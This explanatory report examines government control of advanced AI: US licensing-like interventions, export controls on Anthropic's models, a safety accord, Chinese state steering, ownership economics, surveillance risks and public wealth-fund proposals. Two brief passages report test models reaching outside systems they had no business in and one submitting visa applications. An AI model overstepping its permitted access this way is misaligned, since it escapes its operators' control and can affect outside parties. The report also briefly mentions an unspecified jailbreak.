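# Government control of advanced AI: effects on welfare and the risks of the transition

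## What does government control of advanced AI mean, and how much exists today?

Government control of advanced AI is a state's power to decide which of the most capable AI systems developers may build, who may use those systems, and for what. A state can exercise this power through licences, contracts, security rules or part-ownership of a company, or by running its own development project. In the United States, private firms made almost all of these decisions until 2026, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which released new models when they judged them ready. Then, within a few months, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to hold back a third, and signed a safety accord with six companies. Chinese officials have long had more control over their country's firms, which they steer through registration rules, security reviews and state purchasing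 without taking them over.

"Advanced AI" means the most capable AI systems today and those that come after them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence would be far better than any person at nearly all of it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official US documents, the term therefore now covers ordinary chatbots too.

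### Compared with what, and when

The alternative to government control is the private route, in which several competing companies develop AI under the laws that bind any firm, such as product liability, privacy and competition law. The company decides whether to release a model, and it answers to courts and regulators if harm follows. Government control starts when an official can block a particular model or direct how people use it. The boundary is fuzzy. For example, a duty to report test results is ordinary regulation, but it moves closer to government control once officials start to act on the reports. This report compares the two routes by their effects on welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, including their income, health, safety and freedom. The same policy can improve some of these and worsen others.

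Timing also matters, so it helps to distinguish the first years, when people and firms are only beginning to use advanced AI; the transition, when AI shifts power between and within states; and the long run, after the new arrangements have settled. These periods have no fixed dates.

One possible rule lets officials hold back each new model for some months while they test it. In the first years, the rule deprives patients, programmers and businesses of a better tool for those months, but it may prevent a wave of computer break-ins that the tool would have made easier. During the transition, it lets one government learn about each powerful system, and perhaps use it, before everyone else. A rival government that expects to fall behind permanently might then consider a preventive attack, which is an attack now to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later. In the long run, the months of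 delay hardly matter compared with who held the authority when the transition ended and whether voters, courts or other states can still take it away. If they cannot, the result is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse.

So someone who likes the rule in the first years may have good reason to fear it in the transition. Conversely, a national project might slow useful products for years and still be worth it if it prevented one serious loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot correct.

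### From reporting to ownership

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, describes a continuum of government control with the seizure of a company at the far end. It argues that well before that point, a government can gain custody of models, authority over their release, and the final say over who gets access. The essay describes three stages, with a takeover as a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government or a crisis strikes. People often use the word "nationalization" for this whole range, though it suggests officials seizing a company.

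| Degree of control | What officials can do | Typical means | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Learn what companies are training, and test it | Reports on large computing clusters, incident reports, evaluations, security requirements | Everything, including release |
| Conditional permission | Delay, restrict or refuse a release | Gates on deployment, lists of trusted users, identity checks, limits on releasing model weights | What to build, and how to sell it once cleared |
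| Operational integration | Use the models inside the state and direct part of the work | Classified development, defence contracts, priority claims on chips and power, secure sites | Its commercial business, after the state's claims |
| Ownership | Choose managers and set goals | Partial stakes, a full takeover, a centralized project | Anything from most things to nothing, depending on the stake |

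Model weights, in the second row, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a company cannot take them back after publishing them, and officials can influence the release only beforehand. A centralized project, in the last row, is a single national project for advanced AI under direct government control.

Soft nationalization means moving up this ladder while the firms stay private, with the state exerting control through rules, contracts, security requirements or partial stakes. The case for expecting it, at least in the United States, is that narrower powers can achieve what the government is likely to want without the trouble a takeover would bring. Its security agencies care about cyberattack, weapons and keeping the technology from rivals, and much less about running a customer-service product or an advertising business. Google's and Meta's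 AI work is tightly bound up with their other operations, and even a stand-alone laboratory has contracts for cloud computing, chips and energy. The Cairo Review lists the disputes that would follow a takeover, over compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the constitution, and doubts that anyone could settle them quickly.

Government ownership and control therefore don't always go together, and the extent of control depends on who can stop a release. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but such a stake does not by itself let officials decide what a company may release. The government held no such stake in Anthropic when it took two of the company's models off the market. Trump's interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, which he voiced in early June 2026, mostly concerns who receives the gains.

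### The United States

American officials were well into operational integration before they had settled what companies must report. Anthropic had already placed its model Claude in classified government systems when, in early 2026, it came into dispute with the Pentagon over two uses it would not permit: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both sides agreed that the armed forces should have the technology. According to the Cairo Review, they disagreed about who draws the line between safe and lawful use and strategic necessity.

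The dispute went to the federal courts, where the administration had been fighting to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", Adam Conner wrote in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That label can shut a supplier out of defence work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Press reports in June said the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Integration is therefore far along, but it has mostly let officials use models,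 and the Anthropic case suggests they still had to fight to use them on the government's own terms.

Visibility has a longer and less steady history. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and report large computing clusters. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025. A testing centre in the Commerce Department still examined some companies' models under voluntary agreements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. The administration then began to write a new order.

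The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Security agencies run a classified benchmark of a model's cyber abilities. A model that scores high enough counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order did not define. Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House pulled that draft on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese models.

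Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it does not create mandatory licensing. A commentary in the legal journal Just Security pointed out on 8 June that a president cannot impose a licensing requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Congressional Research Service noted that the scheme would have a gap in coverage if a major developer declined to take part or if officials drew the definition narrowly.

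On 12 June, four days after the Just Security commentary, the Commerce Department used its statutory authority to apply export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the public version of the same model, three days earlier, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in effect it removed the public's access altogether. Officials said they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no specifics. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify so broad a restriction. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare.

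OpenAI limited its next launch from the start, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said openly that officials had asked for this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has now seen what may happen to a company that displeases the government. He writes from a progressive think tank, but his view is common well outside it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes much the same judgement. Its author had predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would work as involuntary preapproval. Others doubt that it is a system at all. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions company by company, without clear rules. Transformer's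 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* questions the motive as well. Its author suspects that the model did not frighten officials very much, and that they had found another way to pursue their quarrel with Anthropic.

These readings are compatible. A licence normally involves a standard, an official who can refuse, and some route of appeal. In June officials showed that they could refuse. The standard is classified, and the framework that the order called for was reportedly complete by early August but still unpublished when Conner wrote for Lawfare in October. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also warns that this secrecy would prevent anyone from checking a partisan decision, such as giving one political party early access before an election, though he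 cites no case of this happening.

The evidence for a permission power is strong but limited to two episodes in one month, involving two companies. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's broad launch was delayed by 12. Officials have shown that they can delay a release by weeks. They are not yet known to have refused one permanently, and it is unclear how a court would rule if they tried.

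The autumn brought agreements of a milder sort. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems they had no business in. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it a company that trains frontier models sets up four layers of control:

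1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, in training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as an instruction to police themselves, but noted that a vague reference to later laws keeps a tougher regime possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, so the accord gives the state very little new control.

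A task force may add more. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of the leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that alerts the government early to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If companies had to use it, this system would give the government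 visibility in the full sense. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. If the 120 days run from that meeting, the task force's report is due in mid-February 2027.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies since September. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for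 external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, an independent division now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may prove important because, if test results are to decide which models reach the public, whoever supervises the testers holds much of the power to approve releases.

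As of early December 2026, the US government can see much of what AI developers do, but only through their goodwill. It also has a real but unwritten power to grant or refuse permission. Integration with the military and the intelligence services is well advanced, though the state owns none of the leading laboratories. Advanced AI development is therefore no longer purely private, and comparing government control with "what we have now" means comparing it with a mixture of private and government control.

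### China

Chinese officials have far more leverage over AI companies than American officials do. They require companies to file and register models, carry out cybersecurity reviews, allocate computing power, steer the purchases of state bodies, pair private firms with state-owned ones, and give instructions through party channels. This puts China high on the ladder for visibility and conditional permission. It got there through standing rules, while American officials improvised. Many people in Washington assume that the Chinese government could also take over its AI companies overnight, which the Cairo Review calls partly true and mostly misleading.

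Because officials have these tools, they have less need to seize anything, which is why the essay uses the term "state steering". A takeover could also destroy what makes the companies useful. The best Chinese laboratories depend on engineers who could work elsewhere, open exchange with researchers abroad, paying customers, and fierce competition between cities and firms. A laboratory that answered mainly to a bureaucracy could lose its best people and fall behind, even with all the state's computing power. Chinese planning documents emphasize pay, talent mobility and support for private firms, which the essay takes as a sign that officials know the danger.

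This is one analyst's reading of official language, and officials who use such language could still change their minds suddenly. On the third rung, the essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the country's military industry, while American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon already use American companies' models. A government can therefore have more control over its companies in general and still, for now, make less military use of them.

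China's current plans fit the pattern of steering. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that supervises the country's centrally owned companies has pushed them to invest more in computing power, support open-source work and coordinate the development of AI for robots. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for state purchases of computing services, evaluation of models, and management of AI risks from a system's design to its retirement. Private firms remain formally independent. Officials gain power over them by building the computers, buying the services and setting the standards, and have little need to own shares.

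According to the essay, the two countries run opposite risks. Chinese officials may steer the industry so heavily that they drive away talent and stifle experimentation, while American officials may leave companies alone until a crisis and then intervene hastily on improvised legal grounds. The June order against Anthropic looked much like such an intervention.

### What would bring a takeover closer

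The Cairo Review names four developments that could push American officials to take more control of AI: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, especially if its own developer says so; a major training run that regulators learn of too late; military dependence on the models; and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos was an early version of the first. The list for China is partly different and includes an indispensable company that resists guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a war or acute crisis over Taiwan, and leading companies moving their computing abroad, out of the state's reach. Evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold might have the most influence. According to the essay, China would probably still tighten licensing and deepen party involvement first, and expropriate companies only if those measures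 failed.

Lawsuits, compensation and the size of the companies are good reasons not to nationalize an ordinary industry, but they might not prevent a takeover of AI companies. A government convinced that superintelligence was near and dangerous would probably find a way past these obstacles, or would leave the companies privately owned on paper while making every important decision itself. The usual reply is that concern would build over several years, officials would try lesser powers first, and whether they went further would depend on how well those worked.

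The events of 2026 partly support both sides. An administration that had come into office opposing AI regulation forced Anthropic to withdraw models about two months after the Mythos announcement, much faster than a gradual build-up over years would suggest. But it used an old power and left Anthropic in private hands, and the models were back in less than three weeks.

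## How would government control affect services, innovation and civil liberties at first?

Most people would first notice government control through changes in the price of AI services, how soon better models arrive, and what those models refuse to do. Under private control, several companies sell models that can do much the same work, and customers can often switch between them in minutes. Each company therefore has to keep its prices down and release improvements early to avoid losing customers to rivals. The same pressure gives companies a reason to cut their testing short. Competition also protects customers if one company's models become unavailable. When Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models in June 2026, its customers could turn to other companies.

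Under a state monopoly, users could not switch to a rival, so officials could release improvements whenever it suited them. Officials might still offer the service cheaply or free, but they would have to decide how much computing power to pay for and who gets priority when it runs short. Milder control preserves more of the benefits of competition. Companies that need a licence for each model still compete on price and quality once officials have cleared their models, though a newcomer has to pay for clearance before it has sold anything.

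### The case against control

In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued against government control of AI in any form, from small government stakes to full state ownership. His first objection is the loss of experimentation. Nobody knows which technical approach or product will succeed until firms try them, and a market lets many firms try. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. A government that part-owns the industry has to choose which firms to support and which uses to allow, and Thierer expects it to favour existing firms and methods.

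Thierer also expects cronyism, since companies would gain more from pleasing officials than from pleasing customers. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes and fares, under President Carter. He concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer adds that the United States would give up its lead over other countries, which he credits to private investment and openness to new firms.

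Thierer's last concern is that officials with a special stake in an AI company could pressure it over its models' answers to the public. The Trump administration used its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a stake with veto rights, to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. On speech, Thierer points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a comedian's jokes about Trump.

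The airline and broadcasting cases count against licensing at least as much as against public ownership, because neither agency owned the companies it controlled. The United States already has something close to a licence for advanced AI, so part of the danger Thierer describes exists without nationalization. He would handle AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. That approach has difficulty with harms that buyers cannot see or that fall on people who never bought the product. Competition does little to prevent these harms, and the economic case for public ownership is strongest where they occur.

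### Why an owner's incentives matter

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. Their main example is prisons. If a contract could cover every situation, they argue, ownership would make no difference, because the government could demand the same thing from an employee or a contractor. But real contracts leave gaps, and whoever owns the prison decides what happens in them. A contract can require a number of hours of training for guards, for instance, but it can hardly define good judgement in the use of force.

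In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving the service. The cost cuts save *c(e)* but reduce quality by *b(e)*, and the improvements are worth *β(i)* after their own costs. The government can see the loss of quality but cannot prove it in court, so no contract can forbid it. Society's net gain is

*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. The owner keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage, *b*, and so cuts too much, stopping only when *c′(e)* = 1, where one more dollar of effort saves only one more dollar. The owner earns nothing from improvements unless the government agrees to pay more for them. The two sides split the gain equally, so the owner gets only half the value of each improvement and makes too few.

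A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change. The government takes the damage into account, so the manager has no reason to work on cuts that do more harm than the savings are worth. But the manager receives only a fraction *λ*/2 of any net gain, where *λ* is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the manager. If the government can easily use an idea without the manager who had it, *λ* is small, and public managers have little reason to work on either kind of change.

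An example with made-up numbers shows how the balance can change across three cases. If *λ* is 0.4, a public manager gets 20 cents of each dollar of net gain. Effort *e* saves 20√*e* and effort *i* produces improvements worth 20√*i*, both in millions of dollars. Each dollar saved does 20 cents of damage in the first case and 90 cents in the second and third. In the third case, effort on improvements is also twice as productive, at 40√*i*.

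| Case | Owner | Savings | Damage | Improvements | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | Private | 200 | 40 | 100 | 125 | **135** |
| | Public | 32 | 6 | 40 | 7 | **59** |
| Severe damage | Private | 200 | 180 | 100 | 125 | **−5** |
| | Public | 4 | 4 | 40 | 4 | **36** |
| Severe damage, valuable improvements | Private | 200 | 180 | 400 | 200 | **220** |
| | Public | 4 | 4 | 160 | 16 | **144** |

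The private owner saves 200 million dollars in every case, because the damage falls on someone else. Private ownership is clearly better when the damage is mild, but its advantage shrinks as the damage rises and disappears when the damage reaches about 68 cents per dollar saved. In the third case, private ownership is again better despite the severe damage, because the public manager leaves too many valuable improvements unmade.

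Advanced AI looks most like the third case, because improvement brings large gains and quality cuts could do great damage. No contract can list these cuts, which might include hurried safety tests or lax security around model weights. Hart and colleagues found schools and hospitals hard to judge for the same reason, and in both they saw competition as a possible remedy. If customers buy directly from competing suppliers and can judge quality, a supplier that cuts quality has to charge less, so private suppliers have the right incentives. Competition works this way for much of what people do with AI. A programmer, for example, soon notices bad code. But the programmer cannot tell whether the company tested its model's ability to help criminals hack into hospitals, and the hospitals did not choose the model.

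The model also excludes cost cuts that do more damage than they save, which may be the most important ones for AI. Skipping a month of tests might save a few million dollars but cause losses many times larger. The paper's discussion of the armed forces is closer to this case. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it could not act against a private owner of nuclear weapons until the owner broke the contract, which could be too late. However, the paper argues for using private firms to design weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and the government can specify how a weapon should perform and test whether it does.

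This supports letting private companies develop and sell most AI while the state has the final say over a few decisions that could badly harm outsiders. The state could have that say through regulation instead of ownership. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract, so better tests and clearer rules can close some of the gaps while the company stays in private hands. Their main results assume that officials serve the public. The case for private provision is stronger if politicians hand out jobs and favours to their supporters, and weaker if they take bribes when they award contracts.

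### What happened when ownership changed

Stockholm's ambulances are an unusually direct test of the model, because it is largely chance whether a patient gets a public or a private one. *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) found that the private ambulances cost less and did better on the contract's performance measures, such as response time. But their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, which amounts to about 420 more deaths a year. The private firms appear to have saved money by spending less on staff quality.

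In Swedish elderly care, by contrast, privatization and the competition it brought reduced mortality, according to the blog Healthcare Economist's account of a study by Bergman and colleagues. The study compared death rates from 1990 to 2009 as municipalities opened the service to private providers. The results could differ because ambulance patients cannot choose between providers, whereas a care home with competitors may lose its contract or its residents, though neither study tested this explanation.

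There is much more evidence from ordinary industries, and it mostly favours private ownership. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) surveyed dozens of studies of privatization. Three of these compared about 200 companies' results in the three years before and after the government sold shares to the public. Average profits rose from 8.6% to 12.6% of sales, and inflation-adjusted sales per employee rose at about four in five companies. A study of 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983 estimated that moving from full state to full private ownership would raise annual productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points in the long run.

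Higher profits do not necessarily mean better service. Megginson and Netter warn that governments may sell their healthiest companies first, and that few studies examine what happened to consumers or whether the companies used market power to raise prices. After Britain broke up and sold its state electricity generator, costs fell by about 5% a year, but shareholders received more than the entire gain and consumers were left worse off. In a study of telecommunications in 30 African and Latin American countries, competition was associated with lower costs and more phone lines, while privatization helped only in countries with an effective independent regulator.

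Competition may be enough to make government-owned firms perform as well as private ones, without a change of owner. During the Second World War, the US government took over German and Japanese stakes in 17 American firms and kept some for up to 23 years. Five of the firms had private competitors suitable for comparison, and they did not perform significantly differently from those competitors. But the government acted as a passive investor and planned to sell its stakes, which would be unlikely if it took over an AI company to control it.

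These studies bear on the partial stakes that Washington is now considering. Among the 500 largest industrial firms outside the United States in 1983, those with mixed state and private ownership were no more profitable than fully state-owned ones. In a later Canadian sample, mixed firms did better than state-owned firms but worse than private ones. A minority stake could therefore bring some of the drawbacks of state ownership, at least if officials use it to interfere. But none of this evidence concerns a technology that changes as fast as AI or could do as much harm, and profits don't measure whether a company has prevented a disaster.

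### When licences slowed an industry

US export controls on satellites are a closer parallel to the controls that officials used against Anthropic. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites back under US arms-export rules, after American companies allegedly helped China find out why two of its rockets had failed. Licensing moved to the State Department on 15 March 1999, TerraDaily reported. In 2000 California's manufacturers announced 13 new orders for large communications satellites, against 16 for their European competitors. The US share of the world market fell to 45%, from an average of 75% over the previous decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

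A 2007 government study, led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, reached a similar conclusion. It reported that the US share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The 202 space companies that answered its survey blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. By then, French manufacturers were advertising satellites with no parts subject to US export controls.

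*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) makes the story much less clear. The US share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the strict rules still applied. The telecommunications bust around 2001 had bankrupted some important American space companies. Manufacturers' revenues are also recorded only when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order, so the figures for some of the supposedly free years before 1999 reflect older orders placed under the same arms rules. By 2013 the French company had dropped its “ITAR-free” satellites, and the best-selling model turned out to contain controlled American parts.

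Hoffner's point about delays does not explain the weak orders of 2000, but those figures cover only one year, and European competitors were improving anyway. American companies probably lost some sales and had to do a lot of paperwork because of the controls, but did not permanently lose their lead. A similar delay might hurt AI companies more, since a few months matters far more for a model than for a satellite that takes years to build.

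### What Apollo and GPS had in common

Governments have also run successful technology projects. The Apollo programme landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. The US Defense Department built GPS, the satellite navigation system that phones and aircraft around the world now use for free.

Officials could state clearly what the Moon landing and worldwide navigation projects had to achieve, and check whether they had achieved it. No private buyers were ready to pay for either. The government supplied the money and the requirements, and private contractors built much of the hardware. In Hart and colleagues' framework, this is close to buying weapons, where private provision does well.

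A clear goal is not enough, though. Megginson and Netter's survey includes a study of 92 Arctic expeditions in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, 35 of them funded by governments. All were looking for things like the North Pole or a northwest passage, but the private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, and most of the tragedies happened on the government ones. These differences remained after the study controlled for each expedition's aims and its leader's experience.

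The economist Tyler Cowen contrasts AI development with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb under central control. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises his argument that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a much larger role. A general-purpose assistant has no single goal, and its users keep finding new things to do with it. Each answer also uses computing power that someone has to pay for, whereas serving one more GPS receiver costs the government nothing. A state project would better suit a narrower task, such as building software that protects power grids, where officials know what they want and can test it.

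A government that ran the best AI could keep the full version for itself and give the public a weaker one. The US military did this with GPS until 2000, deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate than its own.

### Surveillance and censorship

A government can use an AI company's models for surveillance without owning the company. It can buy access to a model and have it search data the government already holds, and it can use its regulatory and police powers to demand records and threaten companies that displease it. But a company may still refuse, go to court or tell the press, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic.

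A government that owned the AI developer would not have to give orders to an outside company that might oppose them. Managers it appointed could decide which conversations to store, for how long, and who may search them. They could also change what a model refuses to discuss, or train it to favour one side of an argument. Privacy law and constitutional rights would still apply, but people could enforce them only after finding out what had happened. Megginson and Netter argue that governments can interfere in any firm, but more easily in one they own.

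Internet shutdowns are a cruder version of the same power. According to Freyburg and Garbe, governments in sub-Saharan Africa cut off internet access around the time of almost a third of national elections from 2014 to 2016. They argue that a government's ability to do this depends on its relationship with internet providers, which makes ownership of the providers critical. A country in which most people got their information through one state AI system would have a similar bottleneck. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free-speech organisation, who sees the same danger in a small group of companies empowered by the government.

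Another problem with part-ownership is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to police. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that the government might become less willing to investigate these companies or make them pay for harm. He would put any public stake in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights, and give the government no special power over models' outputs. These limits would reduce the risk to speech but give up most of the control that advocates of nationalization want.

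Those advocates reply that private companies already monitor and censor their users. The companies store conversations, set rules about what a model may discuss, and can change those rules overnight. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that something as dangerous as AI cannot be left to oligarchs while people's jobs and freedom are at stake. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. In the United States, the constitution's free-speech guarantee restrains the government but generally not private companies, so a state-run assistant might have to respect rights that a private one can ignore. However, courts could decide that the assistant's answers are the government's own speech, which it may shape as it likes.

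This reply is strong where a few companies dominate and have much the same rules, but weaker where users can leave. Dissatisfied customers can switch right away, though only in response to things they can see. Voters get one choice every few years, have to weigh AI against taxes, wars and everything else, and cannot punish surveillance that officials keep secret. Private companies also cannot arrest anyone because of a conversation, although they may have to hand it to a government that can.

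A "public option" would combine some of the advantages of government and private control. The commentator Ezra Klein has proposed a government-developed model that competes with the private ones. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacks the idea as an unwelcome expansion of the state. People who distrusted either companies or the government would have an alternative. That protection would end if officials used their power over licences, chips or contracts to push out the private models.

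## Who would receive the economic gains?

People can gain from AI as users, when it gives them cheaper or better services, and as owners, when AI companies make a profit. Most of the gain from past inventions went to users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, because rivals copied them and prices fell. If AI follows the same pattern, access to the products will matter far more than ownership of the companies. But AI could do much of the work people are now paid for, and income that households used to earn would then go to whoever owns the AI. The proposals for sharing profits through the state mainly respond to this possibility.

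### Senator Sanders's fund

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has made the most far-reaching proposal in Congress. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work, which would be hard for Google and Meta.

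According to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public, so the bill is a plan for government control as well as for sharing money.

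The senator's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says that a 5% annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. The payment depends heavily on the size of the stake. The table compares the fund with OpenAI's much smaller offer, assuming the same 5% payout and a population of 340 million.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of all the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | about $1,030 |
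| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | about $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | about $6 |

Even the first of these payments may be hard to make. Many AI companies spend their earnings on growth, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects no normal dividends from them "for a very long time". Without dividends, the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Its voting power would also fall, so the commissioners might have to choose between paying people and controlling the companies.

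The senator's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the loss if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would lose no money of its own, but the annual payments would fall with the share price. A court might also decide that the tax amounts to taking private property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation, and that compensation would remove most of the gain.

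### The administration's talks

Two weeks before Senator Sanders introduced his bill, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that the Trump administration was discussing government stakes in AI companies. Trump confirmed this the next day and said that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). For over a year, OpenAI had been talking to the White House about donating shares. The government already owned shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum-computing companies, often in return for federal money that was meant to come without such conditions, according to Axios's *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). AI developers are worth much more than these companies, so a similar exchange would cost the government far more.

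Officials disagreed about who should hold the shares. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution", in which people own assets from the start, to handing out cash, according to *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (Tom's Hardware).

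The two designs would help different people. Shares in a child's account belong to the child, so a later government would struggle to spend them on something else. But the rules in the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) generally bar withdrawals before age 18, and an account for children would not help a 45-year-old who loses a job to AI. A fund could pay that person at once, as long as politicians did not change the payment.

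In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed that every leading US developer give 5% of its equity to a common fund. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the industry, including Microsoft and Meta, was unenthusiastic. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that some companies might still want the government as a shareholder because it could protect them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. NOTUS also noted that a public stake would make a federal bailout more tempting.

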